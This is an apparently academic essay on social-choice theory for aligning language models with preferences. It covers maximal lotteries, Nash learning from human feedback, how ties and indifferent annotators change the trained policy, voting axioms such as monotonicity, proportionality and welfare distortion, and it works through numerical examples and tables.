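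None of the three populations contains a majority tie. The closest comparisons are 3–2, and with three colours each pair appears about 680 times in the data, so sampling is very unlikely to reverse a 60% majority. Changing the population to an even split wouldn't test a tie either, because with that many comparisons the recorded shares for the split pair would be exactly equal less than 2% of the time. In nearly every run, SPO would train on a majority that arose by chance. Testing a tie would require setting the preference share to 1/2 directly.

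## The social choice view: a tie calls for a set of winners

Voting theorists usually let a rule return a set of outcomes, and a tie is a case where the set has more than one member. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, point out that when half of the voters prefer *a* and half prefer *b*, no deterministic method can pick one without violating basic fairness. For a language model, an outcome is a policy. On this view, the many Nash solutions that a tie produces are the correct answer, and choosing among them is a separate problem.

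### Maximal lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over options, so a policy for a fixed prompt is a lottery over responses. Let M be the matrix of margins, where M(x, y) is the margin of x over y. A lottery p is maximal if

pᵀM ≥ 0

Each entry on the left-hand side is p's average margin against one option y. The condition requires every entry to be at least zero, so no option beats p on average. No mixture of options beats p either, because a mixture's margin against p is an average of its members' margins.

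Maximal lotteries are exactly the Nash solutions of the preference game without a penalty. Since M(x, y) = 2P(x ≻ y) − 1, the average margin of a lottery p against y is 2P(p ≻ y) − 1. This is at least zero exactly when P(p ≻ y) is at least 1/2, and p is a Nash solution when this holds for every y. Holliday and colleagues show that when the preference game has a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the game played for margins has the same equilibrium if its penalty is twice as large.

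The lottery that always gives x is maximal exactly when x is a weak Condorcet winner, and Brandl and Brandt call maximal lotteries "probabilistic weak Condorcet winners". Brandl and colleagues need the no-tie assumption for their claim that a maximal lottery gives one option with certainty if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. In their half-and-half example, always giving *a* is a maximal lottery, although *a* is only a weak Condorcet winner.

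Kreweras published a version of maximal lotteries in 1965 that counts only who wins each comparison, and Fishburn proposed one in 1984 that also counts the margins of victory. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that at least one maximal lottery always exists. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, lists later rediscoveries, including a "game theory procedure" for elections (2010) and the "von Neumann winner" in machine learning (2015).

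### A chain with one tie

Suppose that 70% of people prefer *a* to *b*, 55% prefer *b* to *c*, and people split evenly between *a* and *c*. Twenty annotators can produce these shares if five rank the responses *a, b, c*, five rank them *a, c, b*, six rank them *b, c, a* and four rank them *c, a, b*. The margins are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| b | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| c | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

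Only *a* is unbeaten, since *b* loses to *a* and *c* loses to *b*. It would be natural to expect the model to give *a* every time. The definition, however, sets three conditions on a maximal lottery:

- Against *a*: −0.4 p(b) ≥ 0
- Against *b*: 0.4 p(a) − 0.1 p(c) ≥ 0
- Against *c*: 0.1 p(b) ≥ 0

The first condition gives p(b) = 0. The second requires p(a) to be at least a quarter of p(c), and since the two now sum to 1, p(a) must be at least 0.2. The third adds nothing. The equilibria are therefore all the lotteries that never give *b* and give *a* at least 20% of the time, so the model may give *c* as often as 80% of the time. These are the preference shares that three policies get against each response:

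| Policy | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% a, 80% c | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always c | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A policy that always gives *c* is not an equilibrium, because *b* beats it. Giving *a* one time in five is enough for the policy to tie with *b*.

In any chain of this kind, *c* can get at most M(a, b) / (M(a, b) + M(b, c)) of the probability. In the earlier four-annotator example, both margins are 0.5, so the limit is one half. Oddly, the more decisively *a* beats *b*, the less often the model has to give *a*. If *a* beat *b* by only 51 to 49, *c* could get at most a sixth of the probability.

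There is a good argument that the model should give *a* anyway. Response *a* does as well as *c* against *a* and *c*, and better than *c* against *b*. Game theorists say that *a* weakly dominates *c*, and they often discard equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies. Doing so here would leave only the policy that always gives *a*. The definition of a maximal lottery doesn't include this step, since it requires only that nothing beats the policy.

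Such chains can arise from pooling two groups. Khalaf and colleagues describe English- and Spanish-speaking users who compare three language models. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3, each by 80 to 20. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3 by 80 to 20, and Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If the two groups are the same size, models 1 and 3 tie, and a maximal lottery may give model 3 up to half of the probability.

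### The Smith set and the Schwartz set

With or without ties, Nash solutions put probability only on responses in the Smith set, because any policy that puts some outside it loses to a version of itself restricted to the set. In the chain, the tie between *a* and *c* expands the Smith set to all three responses, as in the four-annotator example, so no response is excluded.

The Schwartz set is a stricter alternative that can differ from the Smith set only when there are ties. Call a non-empty set of responses undominated if no response outside it beats any response inside it. The Schwartz set contains every response that belongs to a minimal undominated set, meaning one with no smaller undominated set inside it. In the chain, *a* forms an undominated set by itself. Any undominated set that contains *c* must also contain *b*, and any that contains *b* must contain *a*, so no other set is minimal.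 The Schwartz set therefore contains only *a*, and an equilibrium can put 80% of its probability outside it.

The Smith argument doesn't carry over to the Schwartz set because it relies on every response inside the set beating every response outside. A response in the Schwartz set may merely tie with one outside it, as *a* does with *c*.

However, at least one equilibrium always stays inside the Schwartz set. Let q be a maximal lottery for the game restricted to a minimal undominated set. No response in the set beats q on average, and no response outside the set beats any response in it, so q is also a maximal lottery in the full game. A developer can therefore choose an equilibrium inside the Schwartz set, but NLHF alone doesn't guarantee that outcome.

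### Why one outcome is not enough

Brandl and Brandt study rules that take the strict rankings of a finite group of voters and return a set of lotteries. They require the set to be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Fishburn argued for this requirement because it would be unnatural to accept two lotteries and reject a random choice between them.

They also require continuity. Suppose we add a second group R′ to k copies of an electorate R, and the rule returns only the lottery p for every k. Then p must be among the outcomes the rule permits for R alone. As k grows, R′ becomes a negligible fraction of the whole, so it should be able to break a tie but not bring about an outcome the rule excludes for R alone.

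Brandl and Brandt use this condition to prove that every Condorcet-consistent rule is also weakly Condorcet consistent. Suppose x is a weak Condorcet winner for R. Take k copies of R and add one voter who ranks x first. That vote turns each of x's ties into a win by one vote and leaves its other wins in place, so x is a strict Condorcet winner for every k. A Condorcet-consistent rule therefore returns only x for every k, and by continuity it must permit x for R.

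The same reasoning shows why the rule needs to return a set. Suppose two options, *a* and *b*, are exactly tied. However many times the electorate is copied, adding one voter for *a* makes *a* the Condorcet winner, and adding one for *b* instead makes *b* the winner. A continuous, Condorcet-consistent rule must therefore allow both options at the tie, and convexity requires it to allow every mixture of the two.

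A rule can avoid returning a set of winners at a tie by giving up Condorcet consistency. Random dictatorship picks a voter at random and returns that voter's favourite. It always gives a single lottery, which is half *a* and half *b* at an even split and changes only slightly at 51 to 49. But at 51 to 49 it picks the majority's choice only 51% of the time, while NLHF picks it 100% of the time. NLHF's output therefore has to jump somewhere between 49% and 51% support for *a*, and the set of outcomes at the tie spans that jump.

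Weak Condorcet consistency is easy to satisfy on its own. A rule that permits every lottery for every electorate satisfies both it and continuity, so keeping the sets of permitted lotteries small requires another condition.

### One more voter

The resolvability condition does this. It requires that, whenever the rule permits more than one lottery, adding one voter with a suitable ranking leaves only one. Maximal lotteries satisfy a stronger version, in which adding a voter with any ranking has this effect. Plurality voting, which picks the option with the most first places, fails the stronger version. If *a* and *b* have five first places each, a new voter whose favourite is *c* leaves them tied.

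The stronger version follows from a theorem that Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton published in 1997. If an odd number of voters give strict rankings, there is exactly one maximal lottery. If voters give strict rankings and there are several maximal lotteries, the number of voters must therefore be even, and adding one more voter with a strict ranking leaves exactly one maximal lottery.

The theorem's proof depends on whether margins are odd or even. With an odd number of strict rankings, the margin between any two different options, counted in votes, is odd. Let S be the set of options that at least one maximal lottery gives positive probability. A maximal lottery p must have an average margin of zero against every option in S. Otherwise p would beat some option that another maximal lottery q gives positive probability, and would then beat q on average, which is impossible because q is maximal.

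The probabilities in p therefore solve pᵀM = 0, with M restricted to S. A square matrix of even size with zeros on its diagonal and odd numbers everywhere else has an odd determinant. If S had an even number of options, the determinant would be nonzero and the only solution would be p = 0, which is not a lottery. So S must have an odd number of options. Deleting one row and the matching column then leaves a matrix of even size, which is invertible, so all solutions are multiples of one another and only one has probabilities that sum to 1.

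The twenty annotators in the chain show what one more voter can do. There are six possible rankings for a twenty-first annotator, and the maximal lottery becomes:

| Twenty-first ranking | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a, b, c* or *a, c, b* or *b, a, c* | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *b, c, a* | 27% | 9% | 64% |
| *c, b, a* | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| *c, a, b* | 9% | 9% | 82% |

If the new annotator prefers *a* to *c*, *a* becomes the Condorcet winner. If the new annotator prefers *c*, the three responses form a cycle and *c* gets most of the probability. With many copies of the original twenty annotators, the three cyclic cases all approach 20% *a*, 0% *b* and 80% *c*. One annotator among many can therefore move the outcome to either end of the range that the tie permits.

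This result partly supports using odd panels, because with an odd number of annotators NLHF has exactly one solution even when there is no Condorcet winner. As before, the guarantee does not hold if an annotator is indifferent between two responses.

### The axioms that single out maximal lotteries

Many rules are Condorcet consistent, so the case for maximal lotteries rests on further axioms. One of them, population-consistency, requires that if a rule permits a lottery for each of two separate electorates, it also permits that lottery for the two combined. Maximal lotteries satisfy this axiom because margins add up. If p has no negative average margin in either electorate, it has none in the combined one.

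Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that a rule returning sets of options can't satisfy both population-consistency and Condorcet consistency. Brandl and Brandt report that, with three options, the conflict first appears at nine voters. An example with nine people and three colours shows how it arises.

Suppose that six people split equally among the rankings red, blue, green; green, red, blue; and blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by four to two. The rule must permit at least one colour, so suppose it permits blue. In a second group, two people rank blue, red, green and one ranks red, blue, green, which makes blue the Condorcet winner. The rule permits blue for both groups, so by population-consistency it must permit blue for the combined group. But among all nine people, red beats both blue and green by five to four, so a Condorcet-consistent rule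 must return only red. If the rule had permitted a different colour for the first group, a matching second group would cause the same contradiction.

Lotteries avoid the conflict because a rule can select a lottery over several colours without allowing each of those colours to be chosen with certainty. The only maximal lottery for the first six people gives each colour a one-third chance. Always choosing blue is not a maximal lottery for them, so the two groups have no maximal lottery in common and the axiom imposes no requirement. Population-consistency is closely associated with Borda's rule, and Brandl and colleagues present maximal lotteries as one possible way to resolve the dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

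Two more axioms concern clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other, as people might rank two paraphrases of one answer. Cloning-consistency requires that adding clones of one option leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged. Composition-consistency also requires clones to split their combined probability as the rule would if they were the only options. Suppose *a* ties with *b*, which has a clone, and two thirds of voters prefer *b* to its clone. If *b* and its clone are the only options, the maximal lottery always selects *b*. With all three options present, the rule therefore permits any mixture of *a* and *b* but never selects the clone.

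Brandl and Brandt prove two characterisations. Both assume convexity, continuity and resolvability, along with homogeneity, which means that copying the whole electorate changes nothing.

- **Theorem 2:** The rule that returns all maximal lotteries is the only one that satisfies population-consistency and composition-consistency. This theorem also assumes faithfulness, which means that if a single voter prefers x to y, the rule doesn't return only y.
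- **Theorem 3:** It is also the only rule that satisfies population-consistency, cloning-consistency and weak Condorcet consistency, among rules whose sets consist of mixtures of lotteries with rational probabilities.

These theorems are the strongest argument for returning the whole set at a tie, because a rule that returns only part of it must break one of the conditions. For example, a rule violates continuity if it leaves out the extreme lotteries, so that at an even split it permits every true mixture of *a* and *b* but neither option alone.

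However, Theorem 2 requires an infinite supply of possible options. Brandl and Brandt report that if the supply is finite and has at least four options, some other rule meets all the conditions but omits some maximal lotteries at certain electorates. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define the options as all texts up to a maximum length, so their supply is enormous but finite. Strictly speaking, Theorem 2 therefore doesn't show that a model's permitted policies must include every maximal lottery. The argument from continuity still applies to an even split between two responses, since it requires only those two.

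The protection against clones is also limited. Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate clones, however close, can change the maximal lottery. Suppose that *a* beats *b* by 50.5 to 49.5, so the model always gives *a*. If we then add a near-copy of *a* that loses to *b* and beats *a*, both by 50.5 to 49.5, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and the probability of *b* rises from zero to a third. Maximal lotteries also violate some axioms that voting theorists care about, notably monotonicity.

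### Choosing from the set

A set of winners can be enough for a leaderboard, but a developer who trains a model has to end up with one policy. The bipartisan set contains every option that has positive probability in at least one maximal lottery. In the chain, this set contains *a* and *c*, so a leaderboard could list both as the top tier. Khalaf and colleagues call the bipartisan set a natural "top tier" when the options are language models. They also warn that models in this set can do badly with particular groups of users, so they propose lotteries that maximise the worst result across groups instead.

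No deterministic rule can choose a single response in every tie while treating voters alike and options alike. Suppose one of two voters prefers *a* to *b*, the other prefers *b* to *a*, and the rule picks *a*. If we swap the names of the two options, a rule that treats options alike must pick *b*. But the swap has only exchanged the two voters' rankings, so a rule that treats voters alike must still pick *a*.

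Moulin proved a general version in 1983, which *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) reviews. For n voters with strict rankings over m options, a rule of this kind exists only if no whole number from 2 to m divides n. With two options, any odd number of voters works. With three options, three voters do not work, because their rankings can form a cycle. With nine responses, the smallest panel of more than one annotator that works has eleven members. No panel of two or more annotators works if there are at least as many responses as annotators.

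Feys extends the impossibility to chess tournaments, sports leagues and other contests. The input is a table of standings with ties, plus any data that might separate the tied competitors. Suppose that relabelling the competitors puts x in y's place but leaves the standings and the data unchanged. A rule that treats competitors alike must then produce the same ranking as before, so it cannot produce a strict ranking, which would change when x takes y's place. The remaining options are to leave the tie standing, let competitors' identities matter, draw lots or bring in outside data. NLHF uses outside data in the form of a reference policy, and its penalty for departing from that policy leaves a single equilibrium.

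Drawing lots treats everyone alike, but the timing of the draw matters. A model that chooses at random for each answer follows a mixed policy, and with even odds users see both responses equally often. If a developer flips a coin once, before training, both responses have an equal chance of being chosen, but every user then gets the same one. In the chain, choosing *a* or *c* with equal probability for each answer is an equilibrium, but a single flip can commit the model to *c*, which loses to *b*. A tie-breaker therefore has to choose among the maximal lotteries, not just between the tied responses.

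Breaking ties by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order or position in a list, takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't treat options alike. If a developer picks the maximal lottery that most favours whichever response comes first in the list, the chain gives *a* 100% of the time when *a* comes before *c*, but only 20% of the time when *c* comes first, even though everyone's preferences are the same in both cases.

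Breaking a tie with a secondary score uses more of the voters' information. Chess tournaments compare tied players by scores such as Buchholz and Sonneborn–Berger, then by their direct encounter, and draw lots if all of these are equal. Reward-based training in effect breaks ties by Borda score, which in the chain is 1.20 for *a* and 0.95 for *c*, so *a* wins. Secondary scores can't break a perfectly symmetric tie, because *a* and *b* then have equal scores on any measure that treats options alike.

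Feys proves that the data on a tie determine only which groups of competitors no fair rule can separate. Competitors belong to the same group if some relabelling that preserves the input puts one in the other's place. Any order within a group is arbitrary. Feys also treats the order between groups as a free choice, which goes too far. In one of the examples, eight voters rank four options that start out level, and the groups are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}. Feys counts eight strict rankings and calls none of them better justified than the others. Yet four of those rankings put *c* and *d* on top. All eight voters rank both *a* and *b* above both *c* and *d*, so the order between the pairs is not arbitrary.

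## The objection that Condorcet consistency is the wrong test

Condorcet consistency constrains a method only when one response beats all the others. A method can satisfy it and still react perversely to individual annotators, ignore 49% of them, or choose a response that does people much less good than another would. Critics of NLHF have raised all of these problems, some of which get worse when preferences are tied.

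### Support that backfires

Voting theorists want a rule to be monotone. If one annotator moves a response up their ranking and changes nothing else, the response's probability should not fall. Maximal lotteries break this rule. Suppose two people rank red, blue, green, and three others rank green, red, blue; blue, green, red; and green, blue, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by three to two, so the model gives each colour a third of the time. The last person then moves red above blue:

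| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the change | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Red has gained a supporter and now beats blue by four to one, but its probability has dropped. Blue is the only colour that beats green, so when blue weakens, green's probability rises. Blue and red each lose half of what green gains.

In practice, NLHF also penalises departures from the reference policy, with a weight τ called the regularisation strength. A large τ keeps the model close enough to the reference policy that red's direct gain outweighs the indirect effect. Holliday and colleagues prove that NLHF is monotone for every profile (every possible collection of annotators' preferences) exactly when τ is at least 3/8. If each annotator ranks all the responses, 1/8 is enough. Published NLHF experiments have used far smaller values. DPO is monotone for every value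 of its constant β.

Two further axioms concern new annotators. Positive involvement requires that adding an annotator who ranks a response first doesn't lower its probability. Negative involvement requires that adding an annotator who ranks a response last doesn't raise its probability. NLHF fails both axioms at every τ, and DPO fails both at every β.

The failure occurs at every τ, but it can be tiny. In the example that Holliday and colleagues use for positive involvement, two people rank four responses *a, c, b, d*, and a third person joins who ranks them *a, d, b, c*. All three put *a* first, but with τ = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, its probability falls from 48.5% to 47.6%. The third person's disagreement about the other three responses makes them more nearly equal, so spreading probability over them incurs a smaller penalty.

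Commutativity comes from the theory of Bayesian updating. If a developer trains on one group's preferences, then uses the result as the reference policy for training on a second group's, reversing the order should give the same model. DPO meets this condition because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on the annotators, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In NLHF, the factor for response x is exp(m/2τ), where m is x's average margin against the final policy. That policy depends on the starting point, so the factor does too. With Mistral Nemo as the starting model and one real set of rankings split in two, Holliday and colleagues calculate that training in one order produces a model that gives one response almost every time, while the other order produces a model that gives a different response almost every time.

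### How often the axioms fail on real rankings

Holliday and colleagues looked for failures in CoVal, which has 1,399 profiles, each with four responses and an average of about 17 annotators. They took reference policies from three base models and calculated what each method would produce. They counted a profile as sensitive if one annotator could change a response's probability by at least 0.01. They tested monotonicity by moving the response up or down in an annotator's ranking, and involvement by removing an annotator who ranked it first or last.

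Few profiles were sensitive. The number ranged from 21 to 332 across the NLHF settings. The table shows how many of the sensitive profiles had a violation of at least 0.01, with τ = 0.01 for NLHF and β = 0.1 for DPO.

| | Mistral Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, monotonicity | 14 of 211 | 8 of 171 | 6 of 172 |
| NLHF, involvement | 15 of 148 | 6 of 110 | 5 of 123 |
| DPO, involvement | 22 of 158 | 16 of 105 | 21 of 107 |

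NLHF's failures on either axiom therefore affect at most about 1% of all profiles. Holliday and colleagues think the share of sensitive profiles is more relevant, since rare failures are little comfort if they are rare only because single annotators rarely matter. For most axioms and methods, the median violation is between 0.05 and 0.1, but some violations are larger. In one profile, an annotator who moves a response up cuts its probability from 59% to 45%. NLHF shows no violations of monotonicity or involvement once τ reaches 0.1.

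Commutativity fails much more often. At τ = 0.01, between 18% and 21% of all profiles can be split into two groups for which the order of training matters. The true figure may be higher, because the search covered only some possible splits. The median violation moves at least 35% of the probability from some responses to others. A developer can avoid the problem by pooling the data and training once, but companies often train in several stages.

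### Do these failures count against the Condorcet winner?

Holliday and colleagues say their examples are grounds for humility about how well either method represents people's preferences, not a reason to reject NLHF. They also note that the axioms that single out maximal lotteries are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity, which weakens one of the main arguments for NLHF.

Without the penalty, monotonicity and involvement can fail only if the original profile has no strict Condorcet winner. Suppose it has one, y. Raising y, or adding someone who ranks it first, leaves it the winner, and every other response already has probability zero, which can't fall. Adding someone who ranks another response x last can at worst turn some of y's wins into ties, but it increases y's lead over x. Nothing beats y and y beats x, so x still has probability zero. The failures are therefore an argument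 about how NLHF handles cycles and ties, not about its choice of a strict Condorcet winner. The penalty weakens this defence, as the example with a unanimous favourite shows.

DPO does not avoid the problem raised by the involvement results. In one CoVal profile, adding an annotator who ranks a response first cuts that response's probability under DPO from 87% to 27%. The proportional Borda lottery is a better alternative. It multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its Borda score and satisfies all of these axioms, but it can favour another response over the Condorcet winner. Many Condorcet-consistent voting rules violate involvement, so a developer who wants both properties may have to give one up.

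Reward-based training can also fail a more basic test, unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Earlier work had shown that unanimity can fail when the reward is a linear function of fixed features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that it can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. The training loss adds up errors over all comparisons, so a model with limited flexibility may get a unanimous comparison between two similar responses wrong in order to fit disputed comparisons between very different ones. The paper also proves that unanimity holds for linear rewards in an idealised case where the feature differences between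 compared responses are equally large and spread evenly over all directions.

When annotators have complete rankings, maximal lotteries never give a response that everyone ranks below some other response. But that result assumes the exact preference matrix is known. A network that estimates the matrix from limited data could still give such a response.

### When 51% take everything

Another objection is that majority rule ignores the size of the minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment instead. If a share w of people rank a response first, the model must give it with probability at least αw. The number α can vary between profiles but must always be positive, and α = 1 means exact proportionality.

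Proportionality is incompatible with Condorcet consistency. When 51% prefer y₁ to y₂, a proportional method must sometimes give y₂, which a Condorcet-consistent method never does. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that trades off proportionality against selecting the Condorcet winner.

Choosing a random person's favourite would be exactly proportional, but pairwise data don't reveal how many people rank each response first. Suppose one population is split evenly between the rankings *a, b, c* and *c, b, a*, and another between *b, a, c* and *c, a, b*. Every pairwise comparison is tied in both populations, but nobody in the first ranks *b* first, while half of the second does. Pairwise data do limit the possible shares of first places. For example, if only 30% of people prefer *b* to *a*, at most 30% can rank *b* first. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are compatible with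 the data and base the policy on those.

The best defense of majority rule is that it gives more users the response they prefer. If a share t of users prefers y₁, always giving y₁ satisfies a randomly chosen user with probability t. Giving each response in proportion to its support satisfies that user with probability t² + (1 − t)².

| Share preferring y₁ | Always giving y₁ | Giving both in proportion |
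|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 50.02% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

When 51% of users prefer one response, proportionality gives about one fewer user in a hundred their preferred response than majority rule does. But under majority rule, the same 49% never get the response they prefer. That seems a bad trade on questions of taste or politics. The case for majority rule is stronger when the majority is large or the minority's preferred response is wrong.

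### Why no simple payoff matches preferences

Changing the game's payoff might make its solution proportional. Shi and colleagues examine a proportional target called preference matching. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model with scores r, the target policy π* gives each response y with probability proportional to exp r(y). When a 51% majority prefers one of two responses, the policy gives that response 51% of the time and the other 49%.

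Their Theorem 5.1 shows that no payoff of a certain form makes the target policy π* the only Nash solution for every possible target. In this form, the payoff is a constant C when both players give the same response, and a smooth function of the ratio between the two responses' target probabilities when they differ. Under Bradley-Terry, a pairwise comparison supplies this ratio. Neither C nor the function may depend on π* or on n, the number of possible responses.

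Shi and colleagues also give a payoff that works if it may depend on n, the number of possible responses, so the obstacle is the dependence on n. The first player receives −π*(y′)/π*(y) when it plays y against a different response y′, and n − 1 when the responses match. The target policy then scores zero against every response. For a target of 70% and 30%, the score is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 7/3 = 0 against y₁ and −0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0 against y₂. With three responses, the payoff for a match has to rise from 1 to 2. Setting this payoff is easy with a short list of candidates, but a language model has an enormous and unknown number of possible responses.

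The theorem is a limit on game-based methods, and reward-based methods can do better here. DPO with a uniform reference policy and β = 1 gives exactly the target policy when the Bradley-Terry model holds. However, nobody has settled what preference matching should mean when the model doesn't hold, such as when majority preferences form a cycle.

### Welfare and distortion

Majority rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to measure the resulting loss. Suppose person i gets a benefit rᵢ(y) between 0 and 1 from response y. A policy's welfare is the average benefit across people. Many sets of benefits could produce the same preference matrix. Each set gives a ratio of the best achievable welfare to the policy's welfare, and the policy's distortion is the largest of these ratios. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 10 means that people might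 be getting a tenth of the welfare they could have had.

The standard analysis assumes that each person chooses y over y′ with probability σ(η(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y′))), where a larger η means more consistent choices. Comparisons therefore partly reflect the strength of preferences, because people with weak preferences often choose the option they like less. Suppose 51% of people get 0.1 from y₁ and nothing from y₂, while 49% get 1 from y₂ and nothing from y₁. Average welfare is 0.051 under y₁ and 0.49 under y₂. If η = 10, the people who slightly prefer y₁ choose it only 73% of the time, and y₂ wins by 63 to 37. If η = 50, they choose it 99% of the time, so y₁ wins with 50.7% and NLHF selects y₁ every time, although average welfare is almost ten times higher under y₂.

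Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved worst-case bounds in 2025, which Halpern and colleagues report. They apply as η becomes large:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method that uses one comparison per annotator | At least about η/2 |
| Maximal lotteries | At most about η/2 |
| Reward-based training without a penalty | At least about η, and at most of order η² |

The welfare objection is stronger against reward-based training than against maximal lotteries. Maximal lotteries can do badly on welfare, but no method that uses the same data has a better guarantee in general, and the worst case for reward-based training is at least about twice as bad. When there is a penalty for departing from the reference policy, NLHF keeps its guarantee relative to policies that depart no further than its own.

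These are worst-case results, and they don't show that the Condorcet winner is usually best for welfare. The lower bound also requires many responses. Choosing uniformly among n responses always achieves at least 1/n of the best possible welfare, so with two responses an even mixture has a distortion of at most 2, however large η is.

### What a tie does to the objections

The reply to the proportionality objection fails when two responses are exactly tied, because any mixture of them satisfies half of the users, the same share as always giving y₁. NLHF permits an even mixture but doesn't require it, so the objection then applies to whatever process picks one response from the permitted set.

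The welfare objection is also strongest at a tie. Suppose η = 20 and nine people in ten get a benefit of 0.011 from y₁ and nothing from y₂, while the tenth gets 1 from y₂ and nothing from y₁. The nine choose y₁ only about 56% of the time, so the overall split is almost exactly even. Yet y₂ produces about ten times as much welfare as y₁, which is the maximum ratio of η/2. A larger majority for y₁ would suggest that it provides a larger benefit, so with two responses the worst case for majority rule is a tie. An even mixture of the two guarantees at least half of the best possible welfare, and at a tie it is one of the Nash solutions a developer can choose.

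The voting axioms can fail at a tie too. In the earlier chain of twenty annotators, where *a* ties with *c*, no equilibrium gives *b*. Adding a twenty-first annotator who ranks the responses *c, a, b* raises *b* to 9%, even though that annotator ranks it last. Whether monotonicity holds depends on how the developer broke the original tie. If training had settled on 80% *c*, the most that the tie permits, and one annotator who ranks *a, c, b* then moved *c* to the top, *c* would fall to 67%. If training had settled on *a* alone, the same change would raise *c* from zero to 67%.

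A tie in the matrix can also result from either indifference or conflict. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one evenly divided between strong opposing preferences. Breaking the tie arbitrarily is harmless if nobody cares, but it gives half of a divided population a response they strongly oppose. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell the populations apart.

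## How an annotator's "no preference" is recorded

Suppose that 30% of people prefer response *a* to response *b*, 20% prefer *b*, and the other 50% have no preference. More people prefer *a* than *b*, so *a* is the Condorcet winner. But NLHF needs a payoff for each pair of responses, and the developer has to decide what the undecided half contributes to it. That decision can change what the trained model does:

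| Treatment of "no preference" | P(a ≻ b) | P(b ≻ a) | How often NLHF gives *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a vote for each response | 0.55 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Forced choice, made at random | 0.55 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Discarded | 0.60 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Strict preferences only, P(y ≻ y) = 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Strict preferences only, P(y ≻ y) = 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Counted as a vote for *b* | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0% |

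The last row is what a developer gets by asking "Is *a* better than *b*?" and reading every "no" as a vote for *b*.

### Half credit and forced choices

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that half credit leads to a maximal lottery. Write S(x, y) for the share of people who strictly prefer x to y, and I(x, y) for the share who are indifferent. Everyone is in one of three groups, so S(y, x) = 1 − S(x, y) − I(x, y), and the margin of x over y is

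M(x, y) = S(x, y) − S(y, x) = 2S(x, y) + I(x, y) − 1

The half-credit payoff is P(x ≻ y) = S(x, y) + I(x, y)/2, so the margin is still 2P(x ≻ y) − 1 and the Nash solutions are still the maximal lotteries. Half credit also gives every response 1/2 against itself without a special rule, because everyone is indifferent between a response and itself.

Many annotation forms have no "no preference" button. For these forms, Corollary 1.1 assumes that indifferent annotators are equally likely to select either response. The share who select x is then S(x, y) + I(x, y)/2, which is the half-credit payoff. The developer can therefore recover the right matrix without knowing who was indifferent, although the random choices add sampling noise.

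### Counting only strict preferences

A developer who divides *a*'s wins by all comparisons, ties included, gets 0.3 for *a* against *b* and 0.2 for *b* against *a*. Suppose that a response scores 1/2 against itself, and that the first player gives *a* with probability p. The scores are:

- Against *a*: 0.5p + 0.2(1 − p)
- Against *b*: 0.3p + 0.5(1 − p)

The lower of the two scores is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.6. Always giving *a*, the more popular response, would score only 0.3 against *b*, while matching the opponent's response scores 1/2. With two responses, this coding always selects the more popular one only if the people who strictly prefer it make up at least half of everyone, including those who are indifferent.

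Taken literally, strict-only counting gives a response 0 against itself, because nobody strictly prefers a response to itself. The scores become 0.2(1 − p) against *a* and 0.3p against *b*, which are equal at p = 0.4. In general, *a*'s probability equals *b*'s share of the decided votes. If 49% of people preferred *a*, 1% preferred *b* and the rest were indifferent, the model would give *a* only 2% of the time.

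Munos and colleagues' original NLHF method assumes that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1, which rules out counting only strict preferences whenever anyone is indifferent. Here, the strict shares sum to 0.5. Giving half credit for ties satisfies the assumption, but so does discarding ties or giving every tie to *b*. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe standard NLHF as counting only strict preferences, which doesn't quite fit the original method.

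### Discarding ties

Half credit and discarding always agree about which of two responses has the majority. Let s be the share who strictly prefer x to y and t the share who strictly prefer y to x. The amounts by which x's score exceeds 1/2 are:

- Half credit: (s − t)/2
- Discarding: (s − t) / (2(s + t))

Since s + t is positive, both have the same sign as s − t. The two codings therefore produce the same Condorcet winner, the same majority ties and the same Smith set. The only exception is a pair on which everyone is indifferent. Discarding leaves no data for that pair, so the developer has to set its score to 1/2 by hand.

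Discarding "no preference" answers divides each margin by s + t, the share of people with a strict preference. If that share is the same for every pair, all margins grow by the same factor and the maximal lotteries stay the same. If it differs between pairs, the maximal lottery over a cycle can change.

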